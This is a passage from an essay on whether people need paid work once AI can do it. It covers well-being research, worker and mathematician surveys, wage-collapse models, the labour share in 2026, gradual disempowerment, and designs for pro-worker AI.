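Thinkers in the opposing tradition regard the end of necessary work as one of the best things that could happen to humanity. John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of this view in "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people's real and permanent problem would then be how to use their freedom from economic worry to live well. He expected people to find the change frightening because they had long been taught to strive rather than to enjoy themselves, and he found the conduct of the idle rich of his day discouraging.

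Incomes in the leading countries have grown roughly as Keynes forecast, but most full-time workers still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he imagined. He kept those fifteen hours because he thought most people would need some work to be content, and he wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible. His view is closer to Leo's than his reputation suggests.

The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. He says employers have too much power over workers' lives, including outside working hours. Firms have broken up secure jobs into contracts and gigs, and the rewards of work are very unequal. People also spend many of their free hours travelling to work, preparing for it or recovering from it, and many dislike their jobs. Danaher accepts that some people love theirs,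 but he objects to a system in which nearly everyone has to have one.

Gheaus and Herzog concede much of this, noting that the worst-paid jobs often offer none of the four goods. The argument from dignity is most persuasive for jobs like doctor or professor, and philosophers, who have unusually good jobs themselves, may overestimate how many jobs it applies to. But some badly paid work, such as collecting rubbish, is among the most useful, so better pay and treatment might help these workers more than abolishing their jobs would.

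Danaher's book came out a year before the paper on achievement gaps and is consistent with it, because the book looks for achievement outside work. One of the futures he favours is built largely around games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In a game, it doesn't matter that a machine could do better, just as people still climb mountains even though a helicopter can reach the top faster.

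In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use leisure well could cope if machines took all the jobs. Children, pensioners and aristocrats already show that people can live well without jobs. He worries more about a later stage, when technology makes effort pointless in leisure too. People would have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them just as fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brains. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would bring up their child better.

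He thinks people could still have pleasure and rich experiences. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that count only if they reach them by their own effort, as in a game. They would also still have purposes that come from relationships and traditions. A woman who wants her brother at her wedding needs him in particular, so neither a more charming guest nor a machine could replace him.

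Under this answer, people would lose their jobs but still be needed in other ways. That may not be enough for everyone. People with jobs are already needed by their families, for example at a sister's wedding, and many of them also want to be useful to strangers.

### What happens when people stop working

Unemployment makes people unhappy, and the lost income explains only part of it. That alone doesn't show that people need jobs, because someone who becomes unemployed usually loses standing as well as work. Pensioners don't work either, but nobody expects them to, so comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of not working from the effect of losing standing.

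In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a German survey that interviews the same people year after year to compare people who retired from unemployment with people who retired from a job. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but they became substantially more satisfied when they retired. They had no job before or after retiring, but what they called themselves and what others expected of them changed. People who retired from a job showed no similar rise on average. Hetschko and his colleagues conclude that unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm, and that retirement releases people from that norm.

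Other research suggests the same. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British people, especially men, less when more people around them were also out of work. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to reconstruct the previous day. The unemployed were less satisfied with life and enjoyed similar activities less. But on average they felt about as good over the day, because they did more pleasant things while the others were at work.

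So a large part of the harm appears to come from lost standing, which a society could in principle restore without restoring the jobs. That gives Keynes and Danaher some support. But most pensioners have decades of work behind them and feel they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed might not feel that way, and studies of pensioners can't show whether they would. All of this evidence also comes from societies where most working-age adults have jobs.

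People may need only a little work. *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), by the sociologist Daiga Kamerāde and her colleagues, used repeated surveys of about 70,000 people in Britain. When people without work moved into jobs of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. But employers wanted these jobs done, and a token job might not have the same effect.

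### Which tasks workers would hand over

People's views about the work they do now are easier to study. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, recruiting them through two online work platforms and LinkedIn. Workers first talked about their job in a short recorded interview. They then rated tasks they knew from their own work, and considered how much they enjoyed each one and whether they feared losing their job. The main question was how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

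Of the 844 tasks, 46.1% had an average rating above 3, the middle of the scale. Only 7.1% averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable or neutral answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, although the correlation was modest, at −0.28. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. Several people in those fields were happy for AI to organise their work but didn't want it to create anything.

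These answers support Leo's view that relief from drudgery is welcome, and they suggest that most people don't value every part of their job. But they don't support full automation. The workers still had jobs and were considering one task at a time, and the most popular reason depends on there being better work to move on to, so their answers mostly describe what they would do with a good assistant.

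Shao and colleagues also report that workers generally prefer more human involvement than AI experts think necessary, and that an equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. This is weaker evidence of what workers want than it seems, because the question asked how much collaboration between worker and AI "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. Some people may have been giving their opinion of the technology instead. A worker who didn't trust AI in early 2025 would have chosen a high level of involvement even if she disliked the task.

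Technical judgements from that time are also out of date. The 52 AI experts in the study put only two occupations, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, mainly in the category where human involvement was essential.

### The mathematicians

About eighteen months later, three graduate students at MIT asked young mathematicians how they felt about AI that could prove new theorems. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% came from graduate students and the rest from postdocs, who hold temporary research posts. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives further percentages from the survey's charts.

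| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a couple of months ago? | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Has AI made you more or less motivated to do research? | 77% less | 10% more |
| Will AI make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job? | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Do you enjoy using AI for research? | 55% no | 31% yes |

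Brandenberger and colleagues warn that this was an informal survey of mood. The form spread through department mailing lists and by word of mouth, so people upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. The answers also describe feelings during an extraordinary few months, and some of those who say they are more likely to leave will stay. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may have worsened since.

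In the written comments, many respondents feared being displaced, which is different from being outperformed. One pointed out that a university could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead of paying for a $40,000 postdoc, and didn't trust administrators to choose well. On that account, AI could replace the postdoc without being as good, as long as it was cheap and good enough to convince an administrator.

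For others, a secure job wouldn't solve the problem. One was less worried about getting a permanent post than about what value they would bring to it in five or ten years. Another had used AI to answer several research questions and was glad to have the answers, but missed the struggle of finding them. A third compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is solid, but someone who crosses it never touches the valley and doesn't learn why the bridge had to be built there.

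A minority of respondents saw no reason to stop doing mathematics. One thought it inconsistent to believe that mathematics is beautiful but give it up because a machine does it better. Another had never cared much about being first and "just wanted to know". They saw mathematics as chess players see chess, as worth doing even though machines are better at it. But chess players can earn money because spectators pay to watch people compete, whereas universities have mostly hired mathematicians to prove theorems, which a machine can now do.

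The most likely remaining job for people is what the survey called "proof digestion", turning a correct proof into something that mathematicians understand, through talks, survey articles and textbooks. There is plenty of this work to do. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, describes the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of computer code, which software had checked before any person could follow the argument. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a readable guide within days.

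Yet more than half the respondents would not want a career in which proof digestion was the main creative task, according to DeepTech. This is surprising, because they also ranked understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics. It is partly because some expect nobody to pay for it, and partly because they want to reach understanding through their own work. One respondent found it insulting when professors sent over AI-written proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". The professors did need that person's help, but these mathematicians, at least, want to be needed for something they are proud of being able to do.

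Mathematicians disagree about how to respond. *Math after AI* (2026) contrasts Max Weinreich, who wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI, with Terence Tao, who says that mathematicians will have to let go of conventional ideas about intellect. Weinreich's plan would make part of mathematics more like chess, which has competitions only for humans. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would evaluate people less by their papers and more by their talks, discussion, teaching and judgement. Either plan could keep people employed in a field where machines outperform them, if someone agrees to fund it.

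### What this means for the design of AI

If people could get the benefits of work outside employment, designers would have little reason to limit what a machine can do to preserve someone's job. In that case, they should automate work as well as they can, and governments should concentrate on income, shorter hours and the social standing of people without jobs. Who would pay for these policies, and whether people without jobs would have the bargaining power to insist on them, are separate problems. Design would still matter in people's free time, because a chess program that helps a player find a move herself is more useful to her than one that tells her the move.

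If people can get these goods only in jobs, designers should pay attention to which tasks they automate. A radiology tool could take over the measuring and the paperwork and leave the doctor with the hard cases and the conversations with patients. Her decisions would still have to affect the result, or she would be paid without contributing. Developers don't seem to choose tasks this way. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups from the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to see automated.

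The evidence suggests that, with enough time and money, people could achieve excellence, find community and earn much of their standing outside employment. Contributing to others is harder without a job, although parents, carers and volunteers do it unpaid. Most people don't yet have the time or the money, so the case for designing AI around jobs is stronger now than it would be in a society with a basic income and a fifteen-hour week. The case also depends on the type of work. It is weak in medicine, where the patient's health comes first, and much stronger in songwriting, where a listener loses little by hearing a person's song instead of a machine's slightly catchier one.

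Careful design won't help much, however, if competition forces people to use whichever tool is fastest. DeepTech reports that 62% of the mathematicians who subscribe to an AI service pay at least part of the cost themselves, and about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics, but feels pressure to keep up with those who do. This person would strictly follow limits if the whole field agreed on them, but no such agreement exists.

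## If machines do the work, who keeps income and power?

A basic income and a fifteen-hour week would help people live well without much paid work, but someone would have to pay for them every year. Most people now get their income from wages. Their work also gives them some power, because an employer who needs them has to meet at least some of their demands. If machines could do the work more cheaply, people might lose both their income and the power to get it back.

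### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson calls this danger the Turing Trap, after the test that set researchers the goal of imitating people. He distinguishes substitutes, which lower the demand for human work, from complements, which raise it. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but people flew so much more that the number of pilots grew. Complements also raise pay, since an entrepreneur will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. A machine that imitates the worker has the opposite effect, because once an employer can choose between the two, the worker can't ask for much more than the machine costs.

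He next argues that most of the knowledge needed to run a business used to be in people's heads, and no one person could hold more than a little of it. Employers therefore depended on many people, any of whom could leave. According to the economic theory of contracts, someone who controls an asset that a business can't do without gets a higher income and a say in decisions. A radiologist takes her skill with her when she resigns. If software can read scans as well as she does, its owner keeps that ability and can sell it to every other hospital.

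Wealth then collects in fewer hands, and wealthy people can use it to influence laws and taxes. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could still share its output with everyone. But people who lived on that share couldn't strike or threaten to leave, so they could do little if those in control of the technology decided to give them less. He calls this a trap because the people who most want to change the outcome have lost the means to do so.

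He compares it with what happened after countries opened up to free trade. Economists had recommended free trade together with compensation for the workers, industries and regions that lost out. The winners gained power and then didn't compensate them.

Brynjolfsson thinks there is too much automation partly because the people who choose it don't bear all the consequences. When a worker loses her job for good, her family and her town suffer too, and her employer has no reason to take that into account. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible and useful. Managers find it easier to automate one existing task than to redesign the business around what people and machines could do together, and labour is usually their largest cost. US lawmakers tax wages more heavily than income from capital.

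He also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but they would still have been much poorer and sicker than we are. This is persuasive for machines that only do existing tasks, but less so for AI that could also do the inventing, which is what OpenAI is trying to build. The bulldozer is also a mixed example, because it took over the digging as well as making its driver more productive. Automating some tasks has often raised wages, so he needs to explain when it stops doing so.

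### How wages can rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats the economy as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary, which machines become able to do in order of difficulty. Once machines can do a task, one unit of machinery does as much of it as one worker. People do the tasks that machines can't yet do.

Each newly automated task then has two opposing effects on wages. The economy can put its plentiful machines to use on one more task, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the people who used to do that task have to move to the remaining ones, which become more crowded. The first effect is stronger to begin with, as in the weak-link model. The second becomes stronger as the human tasks run out. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do, Φ, reaches a threshold:

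Φ = *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Here *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* the amount of labour. At the threshold, each human task has as much labour as each automated task has machinery. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine and earns no more.

One of their examples has ten units of machinery per worker and tasks that can't easily replace one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). The table shows the results of their formulas, with the wage before any automation set to 1.

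| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this example, wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by about 85% when 9% of tasks still need people. Output keeps rising throughout. The long rise in wages would give workers no assurance that their pay would stay high.

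In reality, companies would build more machines as automation made them more useful, and more machinery raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it:

- **Machines learn every task within 20 years.** Wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation arrives. The economy settles into growth of 18% a year.
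- **Machines learn every task within five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end.** Output and wages both keep growing, with output rising by about 2% a year, much as it has in rich countries over the past century.
- **A burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks.** Wages collapse, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

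These scenarios are not forecasts. The 20-year and five-year dates come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 range for the arrival of AGI, and nobody knows how long the tail of difficult tasks is. The basic model assumes that anyone can move into any remaining task. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value. But wages can grow again after a collapse if automated research keeps improving technology.

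Some advocates of full automation expect wages to fall too. Before he co-founded Mechanize, Matthew Barnett put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level at roughly one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could weaken ordinary people's position, quotes his estimate.

People with low wages can still be well off if they own capital. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. But real households own very unequal amounts of capital. With the move from 82% to 91% automation in the table, a family with a large share portfolio would gain a lot, while a family with only its wages would lose most of its income.

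### Workers' share of income in late 2026

The labour share measures how much of national income goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. For a single sector, it is workers' compensation divided by the value of the sector's output, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The labour share of American business outside farming fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point.

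A broader measure shows a similar trend. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits will probably make up less than half of American income in 2026, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, so their levels aren't comparable.

Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of income happened at least a decade before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain it. In the business series, the share fell from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to globalisation, which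 moved well-paid factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent causes.

AI could also lower workers' share of total income without replacing anyone. If a company that designs AI chips makes enormous profits with few employees, that share falls even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. It can fall even while wages rise, if profits rise faster. Crosby reports that American corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026.

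In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He said that if AI companies keep competing, AI might become cheap and available everywhere, and the gains might spread widely, much as they did with the internet. If a handful of companies win, he said, their owners could take most of the gains, and workers' share of income would keep falling. He also said the result depends on workers' bargaining power and on whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

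The figures so far don't show whether wages are heading for a collapse. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers' share of income declines a little even when wages rise forever, and in their static example it falls slowly before it plunges. Falling pay during rapid output growth would be a clearer sign of a collapse.

### From wages to political power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from wages to governments and culture. They argue that people keep large institutions working in their interest deliberately, by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions can't function without human work. This second influence is so ordinary that people rarely notice it. For example, someone can get a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because he does useful work too.

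Governments depend on people in the same way. They need taxpayers for revenue, soldiers and police to keep them in power, and officials and judges to apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite historians and political scientists who trace public education and wider political rights partly to these needs. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI generated most of the tax revenue, watched the population, flew the drones and drafted the laws, a government would have less reason to keep its people educated, healthy and content.

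Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept a human bureaucracy might fall behind its rivals. The effects could also reinforce each other, because companies can spend their profits from automation on lobbying for rules that allow more of it. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are rich but no longer steer the economy or the state. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

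Drago and Laine compare the danger to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals gains little by building schools. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse", their name for the AI version, to be stronger, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need human workers and soldiers.

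Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun if rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that governments and companies will stop looking after people once they lose one reason to do so. Luke Drago himself told the Limitless Podcast that weaker incentives don't guarantee that they will stop caring. He and Rudolf Laine say powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons, first because people bring in taxes and profits, and second because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Full automation would remove most of the first reason, but not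 necessarily the second.

Oil states show how much the second reason matters. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, had the same autocrat for decades afterwards, and received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on the public when they see a threat to their own survival, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the 1970s.

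A government that doesn't depend on people's work for its income therefore won't necessarily treat them badly. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that AI make governments safe from revolt and disobedient soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues claim that it would, which is plausible but harder to establish than the loss of tax revenue. Whether this happens also depends on decisions that governments haven't yet made about who may command automated police and armies.

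Doing necessary work hasn't reliably protected people either. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, yet they used violence to control them instead of making concessions. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and have far fewer rights than citizens. Work gives people power when they are free to withhold it and hard to replace, and many workers have never been in that position.

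### Can governments share the money?

The most direct reply to the Turing Trap is that governments could tax the machines' output and give people the money. If machines did all the work, this would be affordable. At the 18% growth in the 20-year scenario, the economy would double about every four years. If wages originally made up two thirds of output, then after about 12 years of such growth, a tax of a tenth of output would raise more than the original wage bill.

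Drago and Laine think the economy will grow fast enough to pay for a generous basic income only once there are general-purpose robots. If AI takes over office work before then, millions of people could lose their jobs while the economy is still growing at about its present rate and governments are already deep in debt. They also worry that a country that taxed AI heavily could fall behind its competitors. And a basic income in the United States wouldn't help a call-centre worker in Manila, whose government might have no large AI company to tax.

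They doubt that the rich would agree to share. They cite *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. But Scheidel's evidence mostly concerns wealth that people already had. Voters may find it easier to agree on how to share a new windfall, as Norwegians did with their oil.

Kulveit and colleagues have a better objection, that redistribution moves the problem from income to political power. Governments funded by taxes on working people need those people's cooperation. If everyone lived on government payments instead, people would depend on the government, which could punish its opponents by cutting their income. Equal payments to every citizen, fixed in law, would make this harder, but people would have to defend that law in every later parliament without being able to strike.

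### Could everyone own the machines?

Broad ownership of capital is meant to answer that objection. If every household owned a reasonable share of the machines, its dividends would rise as wages collapsed in the model. People would receive this income as owners rather than as benefit claimants, and to take it away, a government would have to attack property rights, which rich people also rely on.

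Public funds come close to this. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to Drago and Laine. Citizens can't sell their part of it, so nobody can lose it through bad luck or bad judgement. But a public fund's security depends on politics. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, even though Alaskans had both jobs and votes, and the state's highest court upheld the cut.

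Individual shares would be harder for politicians to take, but some people would sell theirs, and their children would start with nothing. Starting with nothing would matter much more than it does today. Drago and Laine argue that when work no longer earns much, people without capital have no way to acquire it, so the distribution of capital at the time of automation could become permanent. Even their best case is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where nobody can rise by talent or effort.

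Broad share ownership would also give people income without much control. A citizen with one share in three hundred million can't decide what an AI company builds or whom it supplies. Governments would have to arrange broad ownership before most people lost their wages, while those people still had the means to insist on it.

### People who already live without wages

Another reply is that people's protection comes from votes and laws, not from their labour. Most pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, yet they have incomes, medical care and a great deal of political influence. Children and people with severe disabilities also have legal rights, although children can't vote. No democracy gives citizens fewer votes because they pay less tax.

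Pensioners show that people can keep their rights without being economically useful. But they live among working people who love them, expect to grow old themselves and accept that the old have earned their rest. Pensioners' income also often comes from other people's wages. Payroll taxes fund US Social Security pensions, and the reserve behind them was projected in 2025 to run out in 2033, as Drago and Laine point out. If wages collapsed, pensioners would need a new source of income at the same time as everyone else.

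Citizens of resource-rich states are a closer comparison, since much of their public money doesn't come from anyone's work. Norwegians have kept their wealth and their democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies beforehand did not. This is some of the best evidence for the reply, and it suggests that institutions can survive a change in where public money comes from. But Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and few countries match it. Most Norwegians also still have jobs, pay taxes and staff the police and the courts.

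The Gulf monarchies show that people can have income without power. Their citizens often receive generous benefits but have little say over the governments that provide them. Someone who cares only about living standards might accept this, but it leaves people dependent on their rulers' goodwill, which is what Brynjolfsson fears.

His example of free trade is more ambiguous than he suggests. The workers who lost out had votes and, in many cases, new jobs, but still didn't get the compensation economists had recommended. Having work to withhold therefore didn't protect them. Yet the populist backlash that followed led to tariffs, so voters still had enough power to overturn the policy, though not enough to get the compensation. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out also helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026.

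No country has tested whether democracy survives when hardly anyone's work is needed. The evidence from oil states favours building strong institutions before the money arrives. With AI, that would mean acting while most people still earn wages and can strike, both to settle people's claims on the machines' output and to ensure that humans stay in command of police and armies.

The alternative is to keep people's work valuable, as Brynjolfsson recommends and as Drago and Laine want in the short term. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves certain jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even after machines can do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. They also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

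## Can a technology be designed to augment and not replace?

If some AI tools replace workers and others make them more useful, companies could try to keep people's work valuable by building more of the second kind, and governments could help pay for them. They would first need a way to tell the two kinds apart, preferably before the tools are built.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". By this definition, a tool must let workers do more than before and, as a result, make what they know worth more. Many tools that people would call augmentation don't meet both conditions.

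### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for the mechanics who inspect and repair airliners. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need special training and a federal certificate.

The Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors. It tells the wearer what to do at each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs, diagnostic data and notes. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases, like a flight simulator.

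An airline that bought either tool would still have people working on its planes. With the Automator, it would no longer need mechanics' knowledge and would have no good reason to keep paying for it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect mechanics' pay to fall even if the airline hires more of them. With the Assistant, a mechanic's knowledge still matters, and she can fix rare and complicated faults that she couldn't before. We therefore have to ask both whether a person still does the work and whether the work still needs that person's expertise.

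Even the Assistant passes only partly, because it lets a novice do repairs that airlines used to reserve for veterans, who then face more competition. The only tool that passes fully is an imaginary successor called Liftoff, which trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. It makes their skills more valuable without making anyone else's less valuable, because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such a technology may be rare. They add that Liftoff's first trainees may complain in a few years, when Liftoff II makes it easier for others to do the same work.

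### Why only new tasks pass

The three tools are based on a scheme that divides technologies into five types. The table gives Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, mostly from electrical work.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of existing or new expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at what they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
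| Capital-augmenting: makes an existing machine better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automating: moves a task from workers to machines | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A sensor with which a technician can read blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | Ambiguous |
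| New task-creating: creates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Rises | Yes |

Acemoglu and colleagues don't call labour-augmenting tools pro-worker, even though these tools come closest to what most people mean by augmentation. An electrician with a better cable stripper installs more cable in a day. But if the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount installed rises, electricians earn less.

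New tasks are different because they give people a larger share of the work. Once buildings had data networks, someone had to plan, install and maintain them, and few people knew how. Workers' share of income rose in the United States for the first eighty years of the twentieth century, and it is higher in rich, heavily automated countries than in poor ones. If automation had only taken tasks from workers, their share should have been falling since the first spinning machines. Acemoglu and colleagues think the main reason it didn't is that new expert work kept appearing while machines took over the old. By one estimate they cite, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

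A technology can create good jobs without helping the people who lost theirs. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared across most of the pay scale, including skilled jobs in factories and offices. After 1980, automation mainly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree. New jobs also don't always require scarce skills. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because people could learn the work quickly.

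Acemoglu and colleagues go too far, then, when they write that new task-creating technology "creates only winners". One of their examples of new work is the car mechanic, but the car also took work from people who looked after horses. AI raises a further problem that fibre-optic cable didn't, because a new task helps workers only while people can do it better or more cheaply than machines. Unsolved problems in mathematics are about as new as tasks can be, and AI now solves many of them.

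One answer is that AI is better suited to advising people than to working alone. A machine that acts alone has to be right almost every time, whereas a doctor's stethoscope is useful despite being far from infallible. Epoch's tests of AI on its own staff's tasks suggest that AI is still better suited to advising in much professional work. But the argument depends on how often AI makes mistakes, and AI is becoming more reliable. It is a good reason to build advisory tools now, but a weaker reason to expect that people will always be needed to use them.

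### The same tool can create jobs or destroy them

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, makes a more basic objection. He agrees that a technology can expand what workers can do, but argues that whether this makes their expertise more valuable depends on the rest of the economy. Fertiliser, for example, lets farmers grow more food without taking over any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

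The arithmetic is short. Suppose a tool doubles what each worker produces and the price falls by half. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* stays constant, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2ᵉ. Each worker now produces twice as much, so the number of workers needed is multiplied by:

2ᵉ ÷ 2 = 2ᵉ⁻¹

| Elasticity of demand | Purchases | Workers needed |
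|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Down 50% |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Double | No change |
| 2 | Four times as many | Double |

The same tool could reduce or increase the need for workers, depending on demand. If software doubled the number of scans each radiologist could read, hospitals would need fewer radiologists where patients were already getting nearly all the scans they wanted, and more where the cost had been keeping many patients away.

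This example is too favorable to the tool, because the price halves only if wages make up the whole cost. If wages are half the cost, doubling output per worker cuts the cost per unit by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 2, the number of workers then falls by 11%, and keeping them all employed requires an elasticity of about 2.4.

Automation can have the same effect on the number of jobs. If a very cheap machine takes over half of each worker's tasks, the worker can produce twice as much by spending all day on the other half. The number of jobs then changes by the same factor, 2ᵉ⁻¹. Someone who cares only about the number of jobs therefore has no reason to prefer a tool that augments workers over one that automates half their tasks.

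Whether a technology augments or replaces workers can still affect their pay, and the framework of Acemoglu and colleagues is more useful here. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI to the point of a long strike in 2023. Both technologies save labour, but studios pay screenwriters to make up stories, not to type, so a machine that can write the story threatens the scarce part of the job.

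Tadepalli's other cases, taken from an essay by David Oks, come from banking. Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work but also led banks to want more branches, which helped tellers' employment. That employment fell later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and customers had less use for branches. Tadepalli thinks the iPhone meets the definition of a pro-worker technology, since nobody designed it to imitate a worker.

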